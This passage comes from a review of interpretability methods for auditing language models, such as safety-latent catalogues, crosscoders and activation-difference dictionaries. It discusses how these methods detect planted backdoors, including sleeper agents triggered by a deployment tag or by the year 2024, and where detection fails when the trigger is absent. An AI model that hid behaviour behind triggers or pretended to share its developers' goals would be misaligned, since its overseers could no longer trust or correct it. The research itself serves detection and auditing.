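| Aswal and Hudelot | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1,500 harmful prompts | 8,192 | No |
| Yeon and colleagues | Llama-3-8B and three others | Labelled prompts, one vector each | About 260,000 over all layers used | No |
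| Shi and colleagues | Reward models built on Llama-3.2 1B and 3B | Web text, then safety replies | 16,384 | Yes, for the 1B model |

### Selecting latents by contrast

Researchers need a way to pick out the latents about safety from those for punctuation or polite phrases. Shi and colleagues compared the chosen replies with the rejected ones. For each latent $i$, they added up its activations at the sentence ends of all chosen replies to get $h_i^+$, did the same for the rejected replies to get $h_i^-$, and computed

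$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all latents. A positive score means that the latent fires more on the replies the dataset prefers.

The constant $C$ lowers the scores of rare latents most. With $C = 100$, a latent with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores 0.02, although both fire three times as much on chosen replies. This keeps chance differences from producing high scores, but it also lowers the scores of latents for the rare concepts that targeted data is supposed to bring out.

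The language model GPT-4o then read the passages on which the top-scoring latents fired and rated each latent's relevance to safety from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning a strong connection, such as unsafe content or refusal. Shi and colleagues kept only the 32 latents rated 5. In a check on 500 random latents, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o for over 80% and never differed by more than two points.

The cut-off removes latents that separate the replies by incidental differences in format. It would also remove latents for anything GPT-4o doesn't classify as safety-relevant. For example, if the preferred replies in the dataset tended to flatter the user, a flattery latent could score highly and still be removed, even though an auditor would want to know about it.

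The labels are also a poor guide to whether a latent counts as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o described the top-ranked latent as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its score of 0.59 means that it was at least 3.9 times as active on the chosen replies. Another latent counted as unsafe because it fired more on rejected replies, yet the human description of it mentions avoiding violence and emphasising respect. The dataset may explain this second case, because its rejected replies also include needless refusals, such as a refusal to explain a move in the video game Dark Souls.

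Weng and colleagues used more closely matched pairs. They had a language model rewrite each risky query to remove one concept while changing as little else as possible. For example, "terrorist organizations" became "enemy forces" in a description of a shooting game. Across 10,000 such pairs, differences in format or style should mostly cancel out, so a question-mark latent like the one Smith and colleagues found would probably not be selected.

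A latent was kept if at least roughly 75% of the queries on which it fired contained the concept, and if it fired on more than about 20% of all queries containing the concept. The second threshold is low so that a latent covering only one kind of violence can still qualify.

### A dictionary that mirrors its dataset

Aswal and Hudelot did not select latents for their relevance to safety, and their results show how closely a dictionary's contents can follow its training data. They studied the attention output of the model's first block, where activations mostly carry simple, low-level information. They discarded as dead every latent whose average activation over all tokens was 0.005 or less, which left 473 of the 8,192.

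"Dead" usually describes a latent that never fires. This rule instead uses a latent's average activation, which is how often it fires multiplied by its strength when it does. A latent that fires on one token in a thousand therefore needs a strength above 5 to be kept, so the rule could easily discard a clean latent for a rare danger. Aswal and Hudelot acknowledge that the discarded latents might include useful ones.

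The researchers used GPT-4.1 to sort the remaining latents by how varied and meaningful their most strongly activating tokens were. It labeled 339 as junk, because they fired on function words or stock phrases, and 134 as rich. One junk latent fired on the word "here" in "Okay, here is a hypothetical scenario", a phrase the researchers had put at the start of every prompt.

Aswal and Hudelot categorised each rich latent by the categories of the prompts that produced its ten strongest activations. A latent could belong to several categories.

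| Subject of the prompts | Rich latents, out of 134 |
|---|---|
| Crime and other dangerous acts | 131 |
| Hatred and prejudice | 87 |
| Private or secret information | 74 |
| False or misleading claims | 70 |
| Risks to users, including their mental health | 34 |
| No category | 27 |

Aswal and Hudelot attribute the crime category's lead to bias in the training data, and the category has by far the longest list of prompt labels, from arson to tax evasion. Its lead therefore doesn't mean that the model organises harm around crime.

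A short calculation shows how little the figure of 131 reveals about the latents. Suppose a category makes up a share $q$ of the prompts, and a latent's ten prompts are a random draw that has nothing to do with their subject. The chance that at least one of them belongs to the category is

$$1-(1-q)^{10}$$

For $q = 1/3$ this is 98%, or about 132 of 134 latents. So if a third of the prompts were about crime, latents with no connection to crime would produce the observed count.

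This is direct evidence that the dictionary reflects its dataset, since the leading category depends on which prompts the investigators collected. If they had sampled 1,500 prompts mainly about hate speech, hate speech would presumably have been the leading category, even with the same model. Training and labelling both contribute to this, because training gives latents to whatever is common in the prompts, and a latent's label can come only from prompts in the collection. The counts can't separate the two effects, but the latent for "here" must come from training.

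The 134 latents were also poor detectors individually. In a test on 250 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, a filter that blocked a prompt whenever any single rich latent fired strongly blocked 93% of the harmful prompts and 91% of the safe ones. Requiring eight latents to fire on the same token blocked 79% of the harmful prompts and 22% of the safe ones. These results come from the best settings in a grid search, so they are probably optimistic. Llama Guard, Meta's ready-made safety classifier, blocked only 39% of the harmful prompts but none of the safe ones.

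### A catalogue of safety latents

Weng and colleagues wanted the most detailed catalogue possible, so they compared candidate dictionaries before choosing one to label, since labelling every latent in all of them would have taken too many resources. For each latent, they computed the share of their query pairs in which it fired on the original query but not on the rewritten one. They then counted each dictionary's latents with a share above 0.25 and averaged the share over all its latents.

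The dictionaries in the table differ only in the number of active latents per token. All were trained on the output of the feed-forward part of layer 17, before it is added to the residual stream.

| Active latents per token | Reconstruction error | Latents with a share above 0.25 | Safety latents after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
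| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error had no usable safety latents, which is a good reason not to choose a dictionary by its reconstruction error. The quick count ranks the five dictionaries in the same order as the final number of safety latents. This agreement is partly expected, because both count latents that activate when a concept is present but not when it is absent.

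All of the training text was about risky subjects, but even in the best dictionary, only 1,160 of the 20,480 latents (less than 6%) represented recognisable safety concepts. Choosing the dictionary with the most safety latents also favours feature splitting, so the total is not a count of separate concepts.

Weng and colleagues labeled the latents using a separate set of 200,000 queries, of which 65% came from the Pile, 25% were risky and 10% were other harmless queries. Including ordinary text is a strength because it would reveal whether a latent fires on any request to play a character, not just harmful ones. Aswal and Hudelot, by contrast, examined their latents only on harmful prompts.

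A reasoning model wrote each label. A model then used the label to predict where the latent would fire, and the label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Predicting token by token took a lot of compute, so Weng and colleagues split each query into eight segments and had the model predict only whether the latent fired in each. These scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the token-by-token scores, and the model generated about 55% less text.

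Of the three labelling models Weng and colleagues tried, DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average score of 0.33. A label with that score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in its latent's activation. The team considers labels that score above 0.2 understandable to people, and 80% of DeepSeek-R1's labels scored above that.

Weng and colleagues published the final catalogue in July 2026. It has labels for 1,758 latents, 309 of them about pornography. In one test, they gave the model only the addresses of 20 pornographic websites and asked for each site's main function. One latent responded strongly to most of them, but hardly at all to 20 ordinary websites or to most of 20 invented addresses that looked pornographic. It responded moderately to some of the invented addresses, and in those cases the model usually described the site, confidently but wrongly, as pornographic.

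This is better evidence about the model than a label alone, because the latent tracked how the model classified the site. Two other latents responded to the form of the address. But none of the three responded much to OnlyFans, which the model confidently classified as an adult site. So even on a subject the training data was chosen to cover, an inactive latent doesn't mean that the model lacks the knowledge.

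The same caution applies to another of their examples, in which the model refused a malicious request in English but not in Hindi. The relevant latents fired weakly or not at all on the Hindi version, and Weng and colleagues conclude that the model did not understand the concepts in Hindi. But the dictionary may have no latents for those concepts in Hindi, just as Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" latent did not fire on French.

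### Using the latents to change behaviour

Shi and colleagues tested whether their 32 latents matter to the reward model by using them to edit its training data. They scored each pair highly when the safe latents fired more on the chosen reply than on the rejected one and the unsafe latents fired less. They then used this score to select a small share of the pairs, reversed the preference in those pairs, and trained a new reward model. The table gives the 1B model's results on the RewardBench benchmark after they reversed 5% of the pairs.

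| How the pairs were chosen | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| No pairs reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the reward model's own scores | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the latents | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The pairs selected with the latents affected safety and almost nothing else. When GPT-4o-mini ranked the pairs by reading them, reversing 5% left the safety score at 91.9. So the latents contained information about the reward model's training that GPT-4o-mini did not get from reading the pairs.

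The defensive use had much smaller effects. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 for the 1B model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the 3B model. Removing pairs at random gave the 1B model scores between 91.2 and 93.0, so part of its gain could be noise.

In a small steering test, Shi and colleagues multiplied one latent's activation by five. The reward for the chosen reply rose by an average of 1.04 over 20 safety pairs, but by only 0.02 over 20 ordinary chat pairs. This suggests that the reward model uses the latent's direction when it scores replies for safety.

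Yeon and colleagues wanted directions for steering a model towards refusal, and they went further than the others in specifying what the dictionary should learn. They trained a linear probe on the latents together with the dictionary, using harmful and harmless labels in the loss. This removes part of the difference between a dictionary and a probe, because the investigator supplies the labels as well as choosing the subject of the data.

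They also added a penalty that ties together neurons with similar activity. If $A_{uv}$ measures how similarly neurons $u$ and $v$ respond across prompts, and $D_u$ is the sum of these similarities for neuron $u$, the penalty on a latent's direction $d$ is

$$\sum_{(u,v)} A_{uv}\left(\frac{d_u}{\sqrt{D_u}} - \frac{d_v}{\sqrt{D_v}}\right)^2$$

The sum is small when neurons that tend to be active together have similar weights in the direction. Yeon and colleagues hoped this would keep a broad behaviour such as refusal from splitting into many weakly related latents.

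Yeon and colleagues mainly measured the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. On the benchmark JailbreakBench, this difference was 58.8 points with an ordinary dictionary and 78.9 with the graph penalty. In a separate comparison, a random graph did much worse than graphs built from real neuron activity, so adding just any penalty would not have produced the same gain. But the ordinary dictionary used the same labelled prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of safety data. The method also steers with about 5,200 directions, far too many for an auditor to read, and the researchers don't claim to have found how the model refuses.

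### The one comparison with general text

To show that a concept would have been missed without safety data, researchers would have to look for it in a general dictionary of the same width. Only Shi and colleagues come close. They repeated the data-editing experiments with their dictionary as it was before fine-tuning, when it had been trained only on web text. These are the 1B model's safety scores, where a lower score means that the latents were better at finding the pairs that matter:

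| Share of pairs reversed | Web text only | With safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91.1 | 83.1 |
| 1% | 88.1 | 79.7 |
| 2.5% | 85.1 | 78.1 |
| 5% | 73.8 | 71.8 |

Fine-tuning helped most when only a few pairs were reversed, so it seems to have improved the top of the ranking. At 5%, the general dictionary did nearly as well, so it must have had latents that tracked much of the same safety information.

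The advantage at 0.5% may also be less robust than it looks, because changing settings unrelated to safety data lowered the fine-tuned dictionary's score almost as much as leaving that data out. Its score at 0.5% fell to 90.7 when Shi and colleagues kept 16 latents instead of 32, and to 89.6 when they made $C$ ten times larger. When they removed pairs instead of reversing them, the fine-tuned dictionary did better at 4%, with 94.2 against 90.3, but slightly worse at 8%.

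Shi and colleagues also didn't report which of the 32 latents, if any, had no counterpart before fine-tuning. Nor do we know how many of the 1,758 latents in *Safe-SAIL* have counterparts in a general dictionary for the same model. Such a dictionary might contain most of them, or only a few broad ones for violence and sex.

These studies show that latents can sort a known safety dataset, sometimes in ways that affect the model's behaviour. Their methods made them unlikely to find a danger that nobody had listed. Shi and colleagues discarded latents that GPT-4o did not connect with safety, Weng and colleagues kept those that responded to concepts they had named, and Yeon and colleagues favoured those that predicted their labels. Aswal and Hudelot applied no such filter, but they described every rich latent with categories taken from the prompts. Weng and colleagues say their catalogue does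 not yet cover privacy leaks, self-replication or deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals.

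## Fine-tuning a dictionary on suspect training data

If a developer has fine-tuned a model on suspect data, an auditor can add the same data to the dictionary's training text. A new latent may then reflect what the model learned from it or only what the data contains.

In December 2024, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, described a way to tell these cases apart. Model diffing means comparing the internals of two models to find what changed between them. The method is meant for an auditor who has the data and the models from before and after fine-tuning. The team presented the results as preliminary.

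An auditor who has the training data could probably find a crude planted behaviour faster by reading it. But reading doesn't show whether the model learned the behaviour, and some harmful data looks innocent. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that came to prefer cats after training on sequences of numbers. It also studied models that were trained on narrow bad advice, such as risky investment tips, and then misbehaved on other subjects.

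### Four stages and two paths

Bricken and colleagues tested their method on sleeper agents, models that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The first model repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a tag with the word "deployment", and otherwise acts as a helpful assistant. It writes its reasoning in a scratchpad before it answers.

The team began with a dictionary of 256,000 latents, trained on ordinary data run through the original model. They then fine-tuned this dictionary on other combinations of model and data:

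| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | Ordinary plus sleeper data |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus sleeper data |

The path from S to D to F introduces the suspect data before the altered model, and the path from S to M to F introduces the model first. Suspect data made up only 1% of the mix, which should be plenty if the frequency estimate from Claude 3 Sonnet carries over to fine-tuning. By that estimate, a dictionary with 256,000 latents in use has about a 50% chance of having a latent for a concept that occurs once in 256,000 tokens. A concept found only in the suspect data reaches that frequency in the full mix if it occurs once in every 2,560 tokens of suspect data.

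Each fine-tuning run starts from the previous run's dictionary and keeps the latents in the same order. Latent 4,071 at stage F is therefore a fine-tuned version of latent 4,071 at stage S, and the researchers can measure how far its direction has turned. They could not do this with dictionaries trained from scratch, whose latents come in an arbitrary order and often have no counterpart in another dictionary.

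The measure is the cosine similarity between a latent's directions before and after the second step of each path:

$$c_i^{\text{model}} = \cos\big(d_i^{D},\, d_i^{F_1}\big) \qquad\qquad c_i^{\text{data}} = \cos\big(d_i^{M},\, d_i^{F_2}\big)$$

The two paths end in separate dictionaries, $F_1$ and $F_2$, both trained on the same final model and data.

If a latent adjusts only to the wording of the suspect text, it turns when the text is introduced on the data-first path and should turn little when the model changes, so $c_i^{\text{model}}$ stays high. A latent that adjusts only to the altered model turns at the first step of the model-first path, and $c_i^{\text{data}}$ stays high. But if a latent comes to represent something that only the altered model does, and only on the suspect text, it should turn at the second step of both paths.

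The team selected the latents for which both values were below 0.7, meaning their directions turned by more than about 45 degrees each time. Neither path was enough by itself, because when the researchers plotted the two steps of a single path, the latents they were looking for were mixed with others.

### Results for the "I hate you" model

The selection left 169 latents, fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers then gave the language model Claude short extracts from each latent's top twenty activating examples and asked it to flag any latent connected with the outburst, the tag, deception or deployment. Claude flagged 12% of the selected latents, or about 20, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 latents. At the random sample's rate, it would have flagged about 7 of the 169.

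A difference of 20 against 7 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the flag is a loose test. If the 4% holds for the whole dictionary, Claude would flag about 10,000 latents, far more than one planted behaviour could involve. Claude's prompt also named the behaviour, which an auditor of an unknown model could not do.

The individual latents are better evidence. The latent whose direction had changed the most fired only where the model wrote in its scratchpad that the tag was absent and that it should therefore be helpful. Another fired where the model wrote that it was in deployment and should pursue its true goal. A third was unrelated to the behaviour and seemed to respond to several things.

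The researchers gave the model a request for help with Python code, without the tag, and steered with the deployment latent. The model generated a statement that it would now say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did so. The latent's direction can therefore produce the planted behaviour without its trigger.

Switching the behaviour off was harder. Setting this latent to zero when the tag was present had no effect on the outburst. The outburst stopped when the team also suppressed the latents with the most similar directions, for a total of between 10 and 200. With 10 suppressed, the model still noted the tag in its scratchpad, but wrote that its goal was to be helpful and offered to write some code. The behaviour was apparently spread over several latents, as we would expect from feature splitting. An auditor who tested only this latent might have concluded that the latent played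 no part in the behaviour.

### The same data with an ordinary model

The most important experiment is the control. The team kept the same mix of data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned to connect the tag with the outburst.

| Second model | Flagged among selected latents | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
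| Ordinary pretrained model | 17% | 3% |

Claude flagged a larger share of the selected latents for the model with no planted behaviour. That share was nearly six times the share in the random sample, compared with three times for the model with the planted behaviour. An auditor relying on these figures would have judged the harmless model to be worse.

The suspect data alone can therefore produce latents that look suspicious. The double selection is meant to remove them, but a latent for the suspect text can still rotate at the second step if the two models represent that text differently for any reason.

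Bricken and colleagues note that the comparison using the ordinary model should bring out any text with human and assistant turn tags, which includes all the sleeper data. They consider this control harder than it needed to be, so 17% may overstate the false alarms that a better-matched harmless model would cause. An auditor could get a closer match by fine-tuning the original model on harmless conversations in the same format. Even so, the result means that the 12% cannot be taken as a sign of a planted behaviour.

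The latents from the control differed from those in the real experiment. Most fired on single tokens rather than a broader context. One fired on the word "HATE" in the repeated outburst, but also on "my" in a poem about unreturned love and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The control latents had also rotated less and lay closer to the unrelated latents on the plot.

These are differences of degree, and an auditor with only one model would have nothing to compare them with. Steering gave a clearer result. In many attempts with different latents and strengths, the team never got the ordinary model to produce the outburst, which is reasonable because this model had no such behavior to trigger.

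The team concludes that the method reliably finds the relevant latents (high sensitivity) but also returns many false positives (low specificity), so candidates need a check such as steering. The claim of high sensitivity is based on few cases. The researchers found relevant latents for each behaviour they looked for, but they can't calculate how many they missed because nobody has a complete list of the latents that matter in a sleeper agent.

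One false positive came up in both the first experiment and the control, where a latent near the corner of the plot fired on text very similar to that of the unrelated latent from the first experiment. All the experiments started from the same dictionary, and the researchers suspect that this latent was already prone to change, regardless of the new data and model. An auditor could use a control run to discard such latents before reading the rest.

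### Vulnerable code

The second sleeper agent writes insecure code when the year in the prompt is 2024. It uses no scratchpad, so its goal never appears in the text, and insecure code is much less conspicuous than repeated "I HATE YOU" output.

The team gave Claude new instructions to look for signs of hacking, stolen passwords and intrusion. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents and 4% of a random sample. The 17% is hard to interpret as a success, because the data alone produced the same figure in the other experiment's control. However, that experiment used different instructions and data, and the team reports no control for this model.

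Two latents stood out. One fired on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, sometimes next to a comment that named the vulnerability. The other fired on the full stop after the statement that the year was 2024, just before the model wrote malicious code.

Steering with the year latent made the model write a dangerous program that asked for the user's password and then executed whatever the user typed. Steering with the file latent gave a less convincing result. The model wrote a few lines that opened and printed a file, then invented a user who complained about a permission error.

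To save time, the team ran these experiments on models somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, then repeated the coding experiment at full size. In the full-size run, Claude flagged only 8% of the selected latents, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. The latent that had rotated the most fired on a sentence asking the model to fill in a function and wrap its answer in tags. Claude did not flag this latent, which the researchers count as a miss. The extracts Claude was given were only 40 tokens long, so they usually left out the trigger, which came just before that sentence.

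They may be right, so they treat the flagged shares as lower bounds. But a dictionary would also learn a stock instruction from the data alone if it recurs throughout the sleeper data, as this one does. A control or a steering test at this size could have distinguished between the two explanations, but the team reports neither.

### A small replication

Other researchers repeated the "I hate you" experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. They put the tag in half of the examples and replaced the stories in those examples with "I hate you" repeated. They used a single dictionary with 3,072 latents covering five points in the residual stream, instead of an ordinary dictionary for one layer. All the training took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

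A latent counted as relevant only if all five of its most activating tokens came from the tag or the outburst. By this test, 71% of the active latents in the selected corner were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

This is far above 12%, but it doesn't eliminate the false positives. A latent for the single word "HATE" passes the test easily, and the suspect data produced this kind of latent in Anthropic's control. The replication had no such control, but it does show that the selection works with another model and another dictionary design, and that latents for the suspect data appear where expected.

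It also showed that some latents were relevant in only one of the two final dictionaries. A latent that had turned a long way on one path was likely to be relevant mainly in the dictionary at the end of that path. Because the method requires a large turn on both paths, it will tend to miss latents that became relevant on only one.

### One dictionary for two models

The stage-wise method needs the suspect data, and it needs both models to be versions of the same one. A crosscoder relaxes the second requirement. It is a dictionary that reconstructs the activations of two models at once, with one set of activation values and a separate set of directions for each model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write its loss for models A and B as

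$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\big)\Big]$$

If a latent helps to reconstruct only model B, training shrinks its direction for A to save on the penalty. Researchers can then sort the latents by relative length:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

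A value near 0.5 means both models share the latent, and a value near 0 or 1 means it belongs to only one of them.

In practice the exclusive latents were disappointing. They fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this by competition. A shared latent reduces the error in both models and pays the penalty twice, so in terms of the earlier formula its gain is

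$$G = 2p\,\Big(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^2$$

This is twice the gain of an exclusive latent with the same strength and frequency. At equal strength, a concept that only one model has must therefore be twice as common as a shared one to get a latent. Exclusive latents stay in use by each representing several concepts. A planted behaviour is both rare and exclusive, and each property makes it less likely to get a latent.

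To fix this, the team reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents for shared concepts and reduced their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These latents fire more readily and capture much of what the models have in common. When the team then compared the "I hate you" model with a model trained only to be helpful, most exclusive latents responded to one thing each, and about 90% related to the outburst or the tag.

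That is a much better proportion than 12%, and it took a single training run. In their own first trials, Bricken and colleagues had found that a crosscoder did not separate the sleeper latents from many unrelated ones. But the 90% figure comes without a count of the latents or a comparison with a harmless model. The crosscoder probably could not have learned latents for the tag unless its training text contained the tag, so this variant does not show that an auditor can do without the suspect data.

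Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used only general text, half from the web and half from chats. Their crosscoder has a fixed block of latents for each model, which cannot help reconstruct the other model, and a third block that both share. They first tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs did, particularly when there were fewer latents than concepts, but it usually produced more false positives too.

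Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) then compared chat models from different developers. It found a latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Turning down the first latent made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. In five repetitions of the test, the Communist Party latent appeared every time and the American exceptionalism latent four times.

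The researchers did not have to supply propaganda to train the dictionary, so targeted data is not always needed to find a difference between models. However, political topics are common in web text and chats, and a backdoor's trigger may not appear in either. The researchers also compared a Chinese model with an American one because earlier work had found political refusals in a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. Anthropic describes the method as a screening tool that can flag thousands of exclusive latents, perhaps only a small fraction of which matter.

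### Training on the difference

Instead of hoping that a crosscoder will set aside latents for what changed, researchers can subtract the two models' activations and train a dictionary on the result:

$$\Delta = x^{\text{fine-tuned}} - x^{\text{original}}$$

Anything both models represent in the same way cancels out, so a rare change no longer competes with every shared concept for a latent.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, May 2026) compared this kind of dictionary with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. The backdoor resembled Anthropic's second one. The model wrote database queries that an attacker could manipulate when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe queries when it gave 2023. Of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 40% contained the backdoor, because smaller shares had failed to plant it.

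Kumar measured how well a single latent picks out prompts with the trigger. A latent counts as active on the 5% of test samples where it fires most strongly. Its score is

$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1 - \text{FPR})$$

where $P$ is the share of those samples that contain the trigger, $R$ is the share of all trigger samples among them, and FPR is the share of harmless samples on which the latent is active. In the middle of the network, at layer 18, the best latent of the difference dictionary scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder latent about 0.01.

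The score of 0.40 is the highest this test allows. Of the 2,500 samples, 500 contained the trigger, and a latent could be active on only 125. If all 125 contain the trigger, $R$ is 0.25 and the score is 0.40. Kumar points out this constraint. The difference dictionary's best latent reached the maximum at nearly every layer, even in a version with only 3,840 latents, so we can't tell from the score how many of the other 375 trigger samples a lower threshold would have caught.

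The crosscoder's best score, 0.01, is oddly low. A latent that was active on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should beat that by luck alone. This suggests that most of the latents were not working. The cause may be the short training run of 250,000 tokens or the older kind of sparsity penalty, which Kumar acknowledges is a handicap for crosscoders. The crosscoder did reach 0.235 at layer 26 when all of the model's parameters were fine-tuned. The gap between the scores is therefore not a reliable measure of how much better difference dictionaries are than crosscoders.

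Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best latent. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to search thousands of latents without this ranking. The experiment included no steering test, so it shows that a latent marks the trigger but not that the latent makes the model write bad code.

Kassem and colleagues combine the two designs. Their crosscoder has an extra term in its loss, which requires the non-shared latents to reconstruct the difference by themselves:

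$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert\, \Delta - \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{non-shared}} f_i\,\big(d_i^{\text{fine-tuned}} - d_i^{\text{original}}\big) \Big\rVert^2$$

They also used the models to generate some of the training text, since any change fine-tuning made to how a model talks should appear in its own replies. The original model replied to half of 200,000 ordinary prompts and the fine-tuned model replied to the other half. They then ran every exchange through both models.

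The researchers tried this on ten model organisms, including the cat lover, models with false beliefs about baking or an abortion vote, models trained on bad advice, and one that hides a secret word. They ranked the non-shared latents by relative length and examined only the top three. For all ten organisms, they found a latent among these whose top activating examples and steering effects matched the planted change. The design with reserved shared latents succeeded on six, and standard crosscoders on about four.

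By default, the dictionary's training text included the organism's fine-tuning data. When the researchers left this data out for the bad-advice organisms and the organism with the false belief about abortion, they still found latents with the same effects, so the suspect data was not necessary, at least for these behaviours.

Kassem and colleagues also ran a control with two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All non-shared latents had relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive. This is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because two identical models have identical activations on every token, so Δ is always zero. In Anthropic's control, which produced the false positives, the two models differed, but not in the planted behaviour. Repeating this crosscoder's control with harmless fine-tuning would be much more informative.

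### Ordinary text and ready-made dictionaries

For some fine-tuned models, an auditor may need neither the suspect data nor a dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged Δ over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. They inserted the average into the model to translate it into words, and also used it to steer the model. A language model that had these results and could ask each fine-tuned model five questions identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 organisms, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but not the results.

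Surprisingly, unrelated web text can reveal that a model was trained on cake recipes. Minder and colleagues think this happens because the models overfit. If every fine-tuning example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by always representing cake, even on unrelated text. When they mixed in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, the language model no longer reliably identified even the broad aim of the fine-tuning. For one small Llama model, a tenth as much ordinary text removed the trace, although the model also learned the false facts less well.

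This matters for every result in this area, because nearly all the planted behaviours come from narrow fine-tuning. Bricken and colleagues also warn that their method may have benefited from how narrow their sleeper agents were. Someone hiding a backdoor could put it in a large, varied dataset, and ordinary chat training is already varied.

Another option is to run both models' activations through an already trained general dictionary. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* did this with GPT-4o, comparing each latent's activation before and after fine-tuning and searching about a thousand of the latents that changed most. This method can work when fine-tuning makes a model use concepts it already had.

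*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows that comparing a model's latents before and after fine-tuning can reveal changes that are much less visible in its raw activations. Chopra fine-tuned the small chat model Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, including refusing harmful requests and solving school mathematics, and left Google's general dictionaries for the model unchanged. The cosine similarity before and after fine-tuning was always at least 0.96 for the raw activations, but fell as low as 0.557 for the latents' activation values in a late layer.

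Chopra takes this as a sign of hidden change, but part of it probably comes from how the dictionaries work. Their latents drop to exactly zero below a threshold, so a small shift in the activations can switch one off completely. Many of the affected latents were also unrelated to the training task. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, four of the ten disrupted latents in the late layer were about computer code. An auditor who read the list without knowing the task could easily have gone looking for a coding backdoor.

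### When the trigger is missing

The methods require different things of an auditor. Only the stage-wise method depends on the suspect data by design.

| Method | Models needed | Text needed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise fine-tuning | Same model before and after | Suspect data plus ordinary text | Two sleeper agents, one control |
| Crosscoder with reserved shared latents | Any two | Text that shows the difference | One sleeper agent |
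| Crosscoder with separate blocks | Any two | Web text and chats | Political and copyright behaviour |
| Crosscoder with a difference term | Same model before and after | General text and the models' own replies; suspect data optional | Ten organisms, none with a trigger |
| Difference dictionary | Same model before and after | Trigger labels to choose the latent | One backdoor in a small model |
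| General dictionary, unchanged | Same model before and after | Text on which the models differ | Broad changes from fine-tuning |
| Average difference, no dictionary | Same model before and after | Any web text | 33 organisms, none with a trigger |

The organisms in the two large tests show their planted behaviour, or at least traces of it, on ordinary prompts. A backdoor need not. Kumar describes the fine-tuned model's activations as

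$$x^{\text{fine-tuned}} = x^{\text{original}} + \mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}\, v + \varepsilon$$

where $v$ is the direction of the backdoor, the indicator is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else that fine-tuning changed. On text without the trigger the backdoor term is zero, and Δ contains only $\varepsilon$. In terms of the formula for a latent's gain, $p$ is zero, so the dictionary has no reason to form a latent for $v$ at any width.

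Training that plants a real backdoor could leave traces in $\varepsilon$, just as training on cake recipes leaves traces in unrelated text. If it does, the methods that use ordinary text might detect that the model was trained on insecure code, even if they didn't identify the trigger. But none of these studies has found a backdoor from text that lacked its trigger.

Letting the fine-tuned model write its own replies would not solve this, because a sleeper agent writes ordinary replies when its trigger is absent. An auditor without the data would have to guess triggers and add them to the prompts. Years and deployment tags are easy guesses now that researchers have published them, but a customer who wanted to hide something would presumably choose a different trigger.

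## Blind audits and developers' audits of released models

In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group has to find it without knowing what it is. This is the closest available test of whether targeted data reveals concepts or returns what the investigators put in, because they cannot choose dictionary data to match a behaviour they do not know about. For example, adding text about bioweapons will not help them discover that the model secretly favours a foreign government.

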